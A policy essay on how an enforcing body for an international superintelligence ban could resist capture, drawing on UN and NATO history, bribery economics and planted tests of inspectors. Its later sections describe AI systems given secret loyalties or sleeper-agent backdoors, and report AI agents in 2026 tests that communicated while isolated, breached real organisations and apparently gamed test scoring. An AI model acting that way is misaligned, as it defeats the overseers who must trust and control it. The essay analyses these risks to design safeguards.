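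Scher and colleagues mention hardware that would make leaving harder, though their draft doesn't require it. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that could permanently shut them down. New chips could also be designed to stop working without regular approval from several governments. If approvals lasted 30 days, a government that defected just after a renewal would complete only 13% of a 230-day training run before its chips stopped. If better algorithms had cut training to 26 days, it would finish the run in time. Chips made before the treaty would have no such lock. Either side could also use its switches to shut down the other's hospitals and banks in an unrelated dispute.

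A third possibility is to put important data centres in other countries, where someone could confiscate or destroy them if their owner left the treaty. This would make it harder for the owner to defect, but the host country might take the chips for itself.

### Egypt and the UN force in 1967

The United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF) had stood between Egypt and Israel since the Suez war of 1956. In May 1967 it had 3,378 soldiers from seven countries. They were all in Egypt and the Egyptian-controlled Gaza Strip, because Israel had never allowed them on its side of the line.

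Late on 16 May an Egyptian brigadier told the UN commander, General Rikhye, to withdraw his observation posts, and said Egypt needed two positions that night, including Sharm el-Sheikh. Rikhye answered that he took orders only from the UN secretary-general, U Thant. Over the next two days Egyptian soldiers took over several posts, and the UN sentries left without a fight because they had no mandate to resist. At Sharm el-Sheikh, Egyptian officers demanded a Yugoslav commander's camp and gave him fifteen minutes to reply. Egypt's formal request for the force to leave reached New York at noon on 18 May, according to the UN's *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967). U Thant ordered the withdrawal that evening.

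By then two contributing governments had said they would do as Egypt asked. Historians usually identify them as India and Yugoslavia, which supplied 46% of the troops. In the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General* to the Security Council, U Thant explained that if he had refused, the force would "quickly disintegrate" as governments took their contingents home. Egypt could therefore remove the force without defeating it, by persuading the countries whose soldiers were in it.

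Egypt had made a promise that might have prevented this. In 1956 it declared that it would be guided "in good faith" by its acceptance of the UN resolution behind the force. In a memo that appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1957), Dag Hammarskjöld, then secretary-general, accepted that Egypt had a sovereign right to end its consent, but he thought the declaration limited that right until the force had finished its task. On 17 May, U Thant reminded Egypt of the declaration, but Egypt sent its formal request the next day.

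Many people blamed U Thant for giving in too quickly. Some contributors had raised the possibility of taking the matter to the General Assembly, which might have gained a few days for diplomacy but would not have recovered the posts. War broke out on 5 June, while most of the soldiers were still waiting to leave, and 15 of them died.

An AI authority that hired its soldiers individually, as Clark and Sohn proposed, would have no national contingents for governments to withdraw. Lopez-Claros and colleagues recount that in 1932 Albert Einstein supported a French plan for an international police force but objected that it would use national units that depended on their own governments. Even with individual recruitment, governments could still put pressure on their citizens in the force by threatening their passports, pensions or families.

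### Bases on someone else's land

Hiring soldiers directly does nothing to stop a host government from seizing a base. In July 2016, after part of its army attempted a coup, Turkey closed the airspace around Incirlik air base, cut off the mains electricity for about a week and arrested the base's Turkish commander. By common estimates, the United States was storing about 50 nuclear bombs there. The Americans used generators and kept control of the bombs, but could not have flown them out without Turkey's permission or a fight with an ally.

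A base treaty could require long notice before a host ended its consent, which would help if the host government obeyed treaties. Spreading the force over several countries would help more. If ten hosts each had a tenth of the aircraft, the first to defect would get only that tenth. UNEF's troops were all on the Egyptian side of the line, and U Thant later noted that the force's buffer role might have continued if Israel had accepted some too. The drawback of spreading the force is that each base would need its own mechanics, spare parts and guards.

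Clark and Sohn wanted no bases in the twelve most populous countries, which in 1960 included the United States, China, the Soviet Union and India. A small host with a weak army would have more trouble seizing a base, although a powerful neighbour could put pressure on the host. For an AI ban, the rule would also keep the force's aircraft far from most large data centres. In 1986 American bombers flying from Britain to attack Libya had to go around France and Spain, which had refused them passage, and refuel repeatedly in the air. An international force might face similar refusals on any long flight.

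If the guards can't hold a base, they can still try to make its weapons useless. Fifteen minutes, the time the Yugoslav commander had at Sharm el-Sheikh, might be enough to wreck the electronics of a few parked aircraft, but only if the crews had standing orders and had practised. But under such orders, a false alarm or a forged message could lead the crews to destroy a working force.

### Quotas and mixed crews

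Clark and Sohn also limited each country's citizens to 3% of the force. At least 34 nationalities would have to serve, and one country recalling its citizens would remove at most 3% of the soldiers. India alone supplied 29% of UNEF's troops. But countries often act together, and a quota for each country doesn't limit an alliance's combined share. NATO's 32 members could fill 96% of the force. A limit on each bloc would address this if governments could agree on which countries belonged to each bloc and update the lists when alliances changed.

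The twelve largest countries would also have had no citizens in the top command. This would have made it harder for a great power to run the force through its own generals, but it would also have excluded many officers with experience of large air operations. Many of the people who could sabotage a well-defended data centre are in the United States and China, and the 3% limit would keep most of them out of an authority that needed them.

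In the early 1960s the United States proposed a Multilateral Force, in which several NATO allies would jointly own and crew 25 ships, each carrying eight Polaris nuclear missiles. NATO tested a mixed crew at sea on the American destroyer USS *Claude V. Ricketts* from June 1964 to the end of 1965. About half the crew were American, and the rest came from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and, briefly, Turkey.

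*Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success* describes a trial of a ship with a multinational crew, in which the policy was that no country should supply more than 40% of any department. Everyone worked in English, and sailors slept beside the people they worked with, whatever their nationality. The captain handled discipline with the senior officer from the offender's country. Press's *Mixed-Manning “Feasible”* (1965), a New Zealand newspaper report, described no morale problems among the crew, and the American navy secretary, Paul Nitze, declared the trial a success. Priest (2005), in *In Common Cause*, agrees that it went well but finds that mixed manning had inherent long-term disadvantages.

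The trial showed that sailors from several navies could run a complicated warship, but it gave little evidence of what they would have done if their governments had disagreed about whether to fire. The ship, its captain and his deputy were all American. Turkey gave up on the Multilateral Force early in 1965 and took its sailors home, and at least one American replaced a Turk. Turkey's departure did little harm because its share of the crew was small, but the ship could not have sailed if the United States had recalled its half.

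National units carry the opposite risk. Suppose ten countries each crew one of ten ships. If one country defects, it takes its ship, but the other nine are unaffected. If each country instead supplies a tenth of every crew, the defector gets no ship, but all ten ships lose a tenth of their crew, perhaps including the only sailors trained to repair the radar. Mixed crews are therefore better when seizure is the main worry and the authority can provide spare specialists.

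Even soldiers who stay in the force may obey their own government over its commander. In June 1999 NATO's American commander, Wesley Clark, ordered the British general Mike Jackson to block the runway at Pristina airport in Kosovo, where Russian troops had arrived first. Jackson refused because he feared a battle with the Russians, and the British government supported him. Many people think he was right. Officers with the same freedom to refuse could stop the enforcing body from being misused, but they could also protect a violator who has friends among them.

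### Dual keys and electronic locks

Two governments can share control of a weapon so that neither can fire it alone. Between 1959 and 1963 Britain had 60 American Thor missiles under dual-key control. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Either government could therefore refuse to fire, which was reassuring in peacetime but would have been dangerous if one had hesitated during a Soviet attack.

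A key does not protect a weapon if someone can take it from its holder at gunpoint. In 1960 members of the US Congress visiting NATO bases found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, some guarded by a single American sentry. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the American nuclear weapons in NATO's forces. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code that the people beside it don't normally have. Many later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

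Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but it could not quickly use them because Moscow kept the launch codes. Its engineers might eventually have bypassed the locks or reused the nuclear material. Ukraine gave up the last of the warheads in 1996 in return for money, fuel and security assurances. A lock can give negotiators time to arrange a weapon's return, but it can't ensure that return.

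Locks also make weapons depend on communications. If an enemy destroys the headquarters or jams the radio, crews may be unable to use working weapons. Britain has instead accepted the risk of an unauthorized launch from its missile submarines, whose officers can physically launch without a code from London.

An enforcing body for AI would mostly use conventional weapons, which are harder to lock than nuclear ones. It could require a code for an aircraft's mission computer, but a host country that seized the plane would have years to replace the computer. Controlling the supply of engines and spare parts might slow the host down more. Software for sabotaging a data centre would be the hardest to protect, because a unit that defected with an unlocked copy could make unlimited copies.

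### How many keys to require

Suppose an attack requires keys held by three different people. Each has an independent 5% chance of being willing to help a wrongful attack, so the chance that all three would help is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. But if each also has an independent 5% chance of being unavailable when a rightful order comes, the order will fail about 14% of the time because at least one keyholder is missing.

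Adding spare holders gives better results.

| Keys needed | Wrongful attack possible | Rightful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

Requiring four keys out of five, instead of three out of three, makes a wrongful attack about four times less likely and reduces the chance that a rightful order fails from about one in seven to one in 44.

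A corrupt holder might also refuse to turn a key when the order is lawful. If each holder has a further 5% chance of doing this, a lawful order fails 26% of the time when all three keys are needed, and 8% when any four of five are enough.

As with the council's votes, these figures get much worse if the holders aren't independent. If there is a 1% chance that one government can put pressure on all three holders at once, the chance of a wrongful attack rises from 0.0125% to about 1%. Holders should therefore live in different countries, belong to different alliances and use different communication links.

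A nuclear force that might have to respond within minutes could not tolerate a 14% chance of failure, but an attack on a data centre can often wait. If the holders' availability changes independently from day to day, trying again the next day would reduce the chance of failure to 2%. Trying again would not help if a holder was missing because a government had locked him up.

### Why armed forces turn on those they serve

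Every state with an army faces a version of this problem. Soldiers strong enough to defend a government are also strong enough to overthrow it, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. This seems to mean that a ruler facing a powerful enemy must build a large army and accept a greater risk of a coup.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this reasoning is flawed. Officers who overthrow a government still have to defeat its enemies, so a coup is less attractive when those enemies are strong.

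In a simplified example, officers value ruling the country at 100 and their present positions at 40. Both are worth nothing if the country falls. A coup has an even chance of success and leaves the officers with nothing if it fails. Against a weak enemy, the country has a 95% chance of surviving if the army stays loyal and 90% if a coup succeeds. Loyalty is then worth 38 to the officers and a coup 45, so they rebel. Against a strong enemy, those chances fall to 60% and 30%. Loyalty is then worth 24 and a coup 15, so they stay loyal.

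In McMahon and Slantchev's model, officers can rebel when they and the ruler disagree about the danger from an enemy. In the example, a ruler who thinks the enemy is strong expects positions worth 40 to satisfy his officers, but they rebel if they know the enemy is weak. Better pay and promotions that raised the value of their positions to 48 would have kept them loyal, but the ruler saw no reason to offer more.

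McMahon and Slantchev cite one study that found coups less likely during wars and another that found them less likely even during crises. Both findings fit the theory, though governments that fear their own armies may also avoid wars.

For an enforcing body, the enemy is a state close to building superintelligence. Officers who thought such a project might kill everyone would have a strong reason to stay loyal while it was under way. But if the ban worked for twenty years, they might never see a serious violation, and some would start to doubt the danger. The council might not notice their doubts, and judging by the model, this kind of disagreement leads to coups.

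Rebels in a force that serves many states would also have less to gain than plotters in a national army, who can seize a government along with its treasury and tax system. The force's headquarters would have none of these, and the rebels would still depend on member states for money and fuel. Unless the force was stronger than the national armies around it, its commanders would have trouble ruling anyone. Units would be more likely to go home with their weapons or join a host government than to try to seize power. They could also stay at their posts and do nothing, especially if they expected the violator to succeed and hoped it would reward them.

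Rulers often protect themselves from coups by creating a second armed force, such as a presidential guard, outside the army's chain of command. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied this practice, called counterbalancing, using data on security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), she finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers with such forces, because someone is there to resist. But she doesn't find that these forces reliably deter attempts, and creating a new one makes an attempt more likely soon afterwards, probably because the army resents the rival.

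An enforcing body could copy this arrangement by drawing its base guards and pilots from different countries and putting them under different commanders. De Bruin's findings suggest doing this from the start, before the pilots have a position to defend. A national ruler usually chooses guards who are personally loyal to him, but no group would be equally loyal to every member of a council. If most of the guards came from China's allies and most of the pilots from America's, each group might prevent the other from stealing the aircraft. But if the two governments quarrelled, the guards could block the runway during a lawful mission.

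## Keeping staff, intelligence and computer systems from being corrupted

Corruption inside the enforcing body is harder to notice than a host government's seizure of an airbase, because the inspectors still visit data centres and the council still votes on their reports. Corruption of this kind has happened in international bodies before, including twice in their dealings with Iraq.

### American spies among the UN inspectors

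The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's missile, chemical and biological sites from 1991 and eventually monitored more than 300 of them by camera. Inspectors at first drove to the sites to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas inside to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, as Gellman (1999) revealed in the Washington Post.

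UNSCOM's leaders knew about a separate operation that listened to the Iraqi units hiding weapons from the inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States gave them the intercepts that helped with disarmament and kept the rest. But the antennas in the relays collected ordinary military traffic, which UNSCOM had no use for. By Gellman's account, Washington told neither of UNSCOM's successive chairmen, Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler, about the antennas. The CIA informed only their American deputy, so that headquarters staff wouldn't interfere. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians kept taking the relays apart and should have found anything odd.

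American officials had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control. They decided that discovery was unlikely and that the intelligence was worth the risk.

UNSCOM could do little to prevent this because it depended on governments for almost everything, including most of its staff, whom governments lent and paid. Its spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, recalled in a United Nations oral history that the British Foreign Office had found and paid for him. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American air force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer who designed the relays over how little he disclosed about his work. The US government eventually recalled the colonel. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff noticed radio bursts from the ground when American spy planes flew over, but they couldn't identify the source.

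The inspectors had already left Iraq when the story came out, and it made their return harder. Earlier reports of spying had led diplomats to doubt that the inspection system would survive, according to Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended to the Security Council that the UN employ more of the inspectors itself and that intelligence flow only from governments to the inspectors (Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*).

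UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, mostly followed this advice. It hired its staff on UN contracts, bought its own equipment and commercial satellite pictures, and received all intelligence from governments through one office. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* also describes the drawbacks. Governments had often lent UNSCOM their best experts for free, and some may have told UNMOVIC less because they got no information in return.

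UNMOVIC used encryption supplied by a member government and accepted that the most capable intelligence services might be able to read its messages, since it mainly needed to keep the messages secret from Iraq. That compromise would not suit a ban on superintelligence, because the countries under inspection would include those best at breaking codes.

### Bribes in the Oil-for-Food Programme

From December 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil despite sanctions, as long as the money went into a UN account that paid for food, medicine and other approved goods. Iraq could choose its own customers and suppliers, and it made many of them pay to get contracts. These illicit payments came to about $1.8 billion, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005). The committee, led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank,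 linked surcharges to the contracts of 139 of the 248 companies that bought oil, and kickbacks to those of 2,253 of the 3,614 that sold goods. Some of those companies may not have known, because an agent could have paid without telling them.

Corruption also reached the UN official who ran the programme, Benon Sevan. He asked Iraq to allocate oil to a small trading company, which made about $1.5 million from it and sent $579,669 to a Swiss account controlled by a friend of his. The friend withdrew cash in Geneva, and soon afterwards Sevan and his wife deposited cash in New York, totalling $147,184 according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Third Interim Report* (2005). Sevan denied wrongdoing, returned to Cyprus and never stood trial. Alexander Yakovlev, a UN procurement officer, received more than $950,000 from UN contractors and pleaded guilty in an American court.

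The UN required senior officials to disclose their finances. Sevan reported that an aunt had given him $160,000 in cash, although she had lived modestly in Cyprus. His answer was suspicious, but the disclosure did no good until outside investigators compared it with bank records. Auditing was also weak. A Security Council committee kept much of the administrative control, so neither the council nor the UN's own leadership was fully in charge, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme*. Volcker's inquiry recommended an oversight board with a majority of independent members, and financial disclosure by everyone who helps decide how the UN spends money.

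Iraq earned an estimated $10.99 billion by smuggling oil outside the programme, six times what it made from surcharges and kickbacks. Honest officials would not have stopped the smuggling, because the UN's inspectors had no authority over that trade. Similarly, honest inspectors for an AI ban could still miss most violations if their mandate covered only declared data centres.

### Hackers outside the chemical weapons watchdog

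The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague faced a similar threat but suffered less damage. On 12 April 2018 it confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in Salisbury. The next day Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers near OPCW headquarters with equipment for breaking into its networks (ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018)). The Netherlands expelled them immediately, according to DutchNews.nl's *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). Russia denied the accusation.

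The host country's intelligence service, with British help, was the safeguard that worked. In 2022 the Netherlands also stopped a Russian officer posing as a Brazilian from starting an internship at the International Criminal Court, which is also in The Hague. An enforcing body would benefit from a host as capable as the Netherlands. But a capable host is also well placed to spy on the body, which would need its own security staff to search the building for microphones, including the host's.

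### What it would cost to keep an official honest

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler worked out how much an official must stand to lose before a bribe stops being worthwhile. Suppose the job is worth R more to the official than the best alternative, and someone offers a bribe of B. With probability p the authority catches him, and he loses both the bribe and the job. If he refuses, he has R. If he accepts, he has B + R with probability 1 − p, and otherwise nothing. He therefore does at least as well by staying honest if

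R ≥ B(1 − p)/p

With a bribe of $10 million and a 20% chance of being caught, R must be at least $40 million. If the official could keep the bribe even after losing his job, R would have to be $50 million.

No international body could pay that much. It would have to pay the premium to everyone who might be worth bribing, while a briber has to corrupt only one of them. For 1,000 inspectors, a premium of $40 million each over a career comes to $40 billion. A government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant could respond by offering $100 million, and the required premium would rise to $400 million. It could also threaten an inspector's family or appeal to his patriotism, and higher pay would do little to counter either.

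Good pay still deters small bribes. If Sevan's job was worth $1 million to him, taking $147,184 would have made financial sense only if he thought the chance of being caught was below about 13%. But a job's remaining value shrinks as retirement approaches, and Sevan was about 60 when he first asked Iraq for oil. Becker and Stigler suggested generous pensions that dishonest officials would forfeit, so that officials near retirement would still have a lot to lose.

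Catching more bribes is cheaper than paying staff more. If the chance of catching a bribe rose from 20% to 80%, the pay premium needed for staff to resist a $10 million bribe would fall from $40 million to $2.5 million. Catching that many would require good investigators, whom a government could also try to bribe.

### Testing the inspectors

The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* If every inspector needs another inspector, the chain never ends. Hurwicz thought it could end if somebody at some level enforced the rules from conviction, whatever the reward. Many people who joined a body they believed was preventing human extinction would plausibly do this, but they would be hard to identify because a spy would claim the same conviction.

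In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), David Rahman proposed a way to test monitors. An employer occasionally tells a worker in secret to break the rules, and rewards the monitor for reporting it. The monitor can't tell planted violations from real ones, so he has a reason to check carefully every time. American airports have used a simpler version. In 2015, news outlets reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Without the tests, the screeners' failure to find weapons might have looked like evidence that nobody was carrying any.

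An enforcing body could test its analysts by inserting false signs of illegal training into the data they receive. This would expose careless analysts, but a bribed one would be harder to catch. He knows which site he has promised to protect, so he could report every false sign from the other sites and build an excellent record. To catch him, the body would have to insert false signs into the data from every site or hide the names of the sites from him.

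Suppose one in five of the apparent violations at each site is planted as a test. An analyst who hides one violation has a 20% chance of being caught. If he has to hide five to protect a long training run, the chance rises to 67%, and the job premium needed to make him refuse a $10 million bribe falls from $40 million to about $4.9 million.

The tests stop working if the tester who plants the violations tells the analyst which ones are fake. To arrange this, a briber would have to bribe both of them, and either might report the offer. The enforcing body could make this harder by keeping its testers in another country, hiring them from a rival bloc and never letting them learn which analyst will see their work. It would also need to keep careful records of the tests, so that nobody mistook a planted violation for a real one and ordered an attack. Someone outside the chain of command would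 have to be able to stop that mistake, and that person would also be a target for bribery.

### Whistleblowers

Corrupt schemes often fail because someone talks. Suppose each person who knows about a scheme has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 23% if five people know and 92% if fifty do. A government that wanted to hide a large AI project from inspectors would have to keep many engineers, electricians and guards quiet.

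Scher and colleagues count on whistleblowers to help find hidden chips and banned research, and Article X of their draft treaty provides for protecting them. Protecting them would be difficult. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona reactor, described the country's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. A researcher who exposed a secret training run would need a safe country to live in, probably with his family, before his government found out.

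The enforcing body's staff would need protection from the body itself. In 2014 Anders Kompass, a UN human rights official, gave French authorities an internal report about peacekeepers in the Central African Republic who had sexually abused children. The UN suspended him the following year for leaking it. A tribunal ordered the UN to lift the suspension, and an investigation later cleared him, but he resigned soon afterwards.

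Whistleblowers should be able to report to someone other than their own managers. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China choose the head of the technical body, so an analyst with evidence against both governments would have reason to distrust everyone above him. An independent inspector-general could help, particularly if the founding governments could not dismiss him or read his files.

Some whistleblowers will be lying. A government could send a false witness to accuse a rival, and an informant acting on his own can also mislead, as Curveball did when he falsely told several governments that Iraq had mobile weapons factories. A tip alone should therefore be enough to start an inspection but never enough to justify an attack. Inspections shouldn't require proof first, because the people who know most about a secret project often can't carry documents out of it.

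### Intelligence from interested governments

The enforcing body would also depend on governments for much of its information. Under MIRI's draft, national intelligence agencies would help find existing AI chips. Those agencies work for governments, which have reasons to accuse their rivals and protect their friends.

Inspections can guard against false intelligence, as they did in Iraq, because inspectors can check an accusation by visiting the site. UN inspectors (UNMOVIC) carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months before the 2003 invasion. Their chairman, Hans Blix, said they had visited many places named by intelligence agencies and found something in only three, none of it connected with weapons of mass destruction (Los Angeles Times, 2003). With more time, they could have visited every suspected site, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2004).

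Omissions are much harder to detect. If American intelligence knew about a secret cluster in a friendly country and said nothing, the inspectors would have no false claim to disprove and wouldn't know where to look. Rivalry between the two founders would help here too, unless both wanted the same country's support. The enforcing body would need its own satellite pictures and electricity data, and it should inspect some sites chosen at random.

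Information passed from inspectors to governments can also corrupt the body's purpose. Saddam Hussein feared that inspectors would make his conventional weapons easy targets by telling foreign intelligence agencies where they were. Powell (2004), in *Seeking the Truth*, calls this fear valid. Blix tried to reassure the Iraqis by insisting that governments could give inspectors tips but should expect nothing back. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would instead receive everything the technical body learns. Both might refuse to join without that access, but it would give them a continually updated map of the world's AI chips. Other members would have good reason to worry about how the two governments might use that map in a war.

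To reduce this danger, the body could give the founders only its conclusions and enough data to check a sample of them, and keep exact locations to itself unless it found a violation. The founders would then have to trust the body more than MIRI expects them to. There may be no arrangement that satisfies both the founders and the countries that fear them.

### AI with hidden loyalties

An enforcing body would probably use AI to sort through satellite images, electricity records and intercepted messages. That would save money and time but leave fewer people who might notice something wrong. If software did the work of 45 of the 50 people in the earlier example, the chance that someone would report a corrupt scheme would fall from 92% to 23%.

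Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a similar argument about governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and advanced AI could replace many of them. One of the paper's main concerns is that a few insiders could give an AI system a secret loyalty. The system would behave normally during tests and ordinary work, but serve whoever it was secretly loyal to when it mattered. If developers then used it to help build later systems, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

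Nobody is known to have planted a hidden loyalty in a government's AI, but researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have built small-scale examples. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained the models against examples that provoked it, some became better at hiding it. The researchers planted a simple trigger on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how easily anyone could plant a more complicated loyalty, but it suggests that passing a test is weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty.

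An enforcing body would be particularly exposed through its AI. The ban would stop it from training a powerful new model of its own, so it would probably use one that an American or Chinese company had made before the treaty. UNSCOM was in a similar position when it let American technicians build its relays. Iraqi engineers could open a relay and look for an antenna, but as Scher and colleagues note, nobody can yet inspect a large model's weights and say with confidence what the model would do in a new situation.

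An AI system can also exceed its orders when nobody is secretly controlling it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

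Other developers had similar trouble. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that in September OpenAI shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

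Most of the known cases happened in tests where developers give models hacking tasks and look for bad behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often a system used for ordinary analysis would misbehave. But an enforcing body might want AI for the kind of work that went wrong in those tests, such as probing a suspect's network or sabotaging a training run. An agent that spread beyond its target could damage a hospital or a lawful data centre, and the victim might reasonably mistake the damage for a deliberate attack.

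### What an enforcing body could safely automate

Translation is a good candidate for automation. UNMOVIC never had enough translators, and two translators often read the same document differently. An AI could translate everything and mark doubtful passages, and human translators could check the few documents that an accusation depended on. Cataloguing evidence is also a good candidate, since UNSCOM and UNMOVIC lost or misplaced some of theirs. People can check both kinds of work afterwards, and a mistake does little harm if they find it in time.

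Letting an AI decide which sites deserve attention is riskier, though it may look like routine clerical work. An AI with a hidden loyalty could rank a site that is violating the ban as harmless, and no analyst would open its file. People should recheck some of the cleared sites at random. Suppose the AI clears 1,000 sites and inspectors recheck 50 of them each month. Over the seven full months of a 230-day training run, any one site has a 30% chance of being rechecked at least once. If they recheck 100 a month, the chance is 52%. These checks would work better alongside planted violations, and inspectors must not use a computer that the AI can reach to choose the sites.

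As with votes and keys, using several AI systems to check one another helps only if they fail independently. Three copies of the same model would probably make the same mistake. Models from rival countries would be better, but they may still share flaws because companies often train on similar data. Separate systems might also communicate with each other, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack found a way to do so when they were supposed to be isolated.

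Software should not be able to certify a violation, choose a target, release weapons or change who may give orders. For the most serious of these decisions, the key-holders described earlier should be people, and none should rely on an AI to tell them whether an order is genuine. Requiring human approval would add little protection if the people saw only an AI's summary. They would need the original pictures and records, analysts who could interpret them without the AI's help, and enough time to disagree.

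They might not get that time if better algorithms shortened a dangerous training run to a few weeks. An enforcing body would then be tempted to let software decide faster than people could. It would be better to prepare by training more analysts and agreeing on what evidence would be enough. If people still couldn't check the evidence before the run finished, the body could cut off the site's power or chip supply while they kept checking. A mistaken cutoff would still harm an innocent operator, but the body could restore the power and pay compensation.

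## Leaving states the power to disable the enforcing body

Audits, planted tests and shared keys all work inside the enforcing body, so someone who captured it thoroughly could switch them off. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a single-author draft from 2026, puts the last safeguard outside the body by letting national governments keep the means to shut it down.

### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

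The strategy would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. It would gather most of the world's advanced chips in a few monitored sites, starting with the largest existing training centres. Nobody could do AI research outside these sites if it used more than a set amount of computation. The organisation would supervise the development of advanced AI and pause it if nobody could make it safe. This plan raises the same enforcement problem as a ban on superintelligence would, because every other project would be illegal.

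The author prefers this to a plain moratorium partly because a long pause lets more countries catch up with the leaders. More governments would then be able to build dangerous AI in secret, and the least scrupulous of them would have the most to gain from doing so.

The organisation would borrow its structure from the European Coal and Steel Community, which in 1952 put the coal and steel industries of six countries under a strong executive, the High Authority. The AI organisation's executive would also act quickly, but a council of governments would restrain it and a parliament could dismiss it. The organisation could use advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. National officials would watch its work continuously.

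In 1959, during a glut of coal, Europe's High Authority asked the council of ministers to declare a crisis so that it could impose production quotas, and the ministers refused. A similar council could restrain an overreaching AI executive, but it could also stop an honest one from acting against a violator.

The organisation would punish violators by cutting off their access to its best AI models, then to all its advanced models, and finally to computing power in general. States would also have powers that did not depend on the organisation. About 30% of the members could switch off computing sites remotely, and a similar minority could impose a pause on AI development. As a last resort, any state with suitable weapons could attack a site, so the organisation would build its sites far from cities.

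The 30% threshold is only an illustration, and the author would consider one above 50%. A low threshold makes it hard for a coalition to shield a dangerous project by refusing to act. The author concludes from these overlapping powers that the arrangement would hold up even if someone captured the organisation itself.

### Who could use the switches

If each of the UN's 193 members had one vote, 58 of them could disable the enforcing body, and the 58 smallest have less than 1% of the world's people. Weighting votes by population would let India and China disable it together, since they have about 35% of the world's population. Weighting votes by computing power would let the United States disable it alone.

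A minority could also use the switches for extortion. Suppose ten members share benefits worth 100 a month from the sites, which any three can shut down. If everyone benefits equally, three members who carry out the threat lose 30 and the other seven lose 70. If those three receive only 1 each, they lose 3 and the others lose 97. The members that benefit least therefore have the most leverage. The author wants to allocate computing power according to population and need, which would be fairer and would also reduce this danger.

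An outsider could also pay for a shutdown. From 1652 until the late eighteenth century, a single deputy could end a session of the Polish parliament, and Russia and Prussia bribed deputies to do it. Bribing 30% of a world organisation's members would be much harder than bribing one deputy, but a great power with many dependent allies might get their support without bribes.

Making each shutdown temporary would limit the damage. For example, a shutdown might lapse after 30 days unless a majority extended it, and each member could join only one a year. With ten members and a threshold of three, hostile minorities could then close the sites for at most 90 days a year. But if a captor controlled six members, the other four could trigger only one shutdown a year, which would give them 30 days to find another way to stop him.

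### Whether the switches would work after a capture

The organisation's own engineers would maintain the sites. A captor who controlled those engineers could disconnect the switches before doing anything to alarm the members, and could fake the results of routine tests. Inspectors from several countries would therefore have to test the switches at unannounced times by turning off some chips.

Licensing chips makes it less useful for a captor to disconnect them. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that run only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such a chip would check a digital signature and stop when the licence expired, even if someone had cut its link to the outside world. If renewal needed the consent of more than 70% of members, a 30% minority could shut the chips down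 by refusing. To get round this, the captor would have to defeat the lock on every chip or steal enough signing keys.

Existing commercial kill switches are for owners who want to stop their own software, but states facing a captured organisation would need one that works even when the owner resists. Axios describes a commercial switch from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt anything from a single request to a whole company's account by blocking the credentials its AI agents need.

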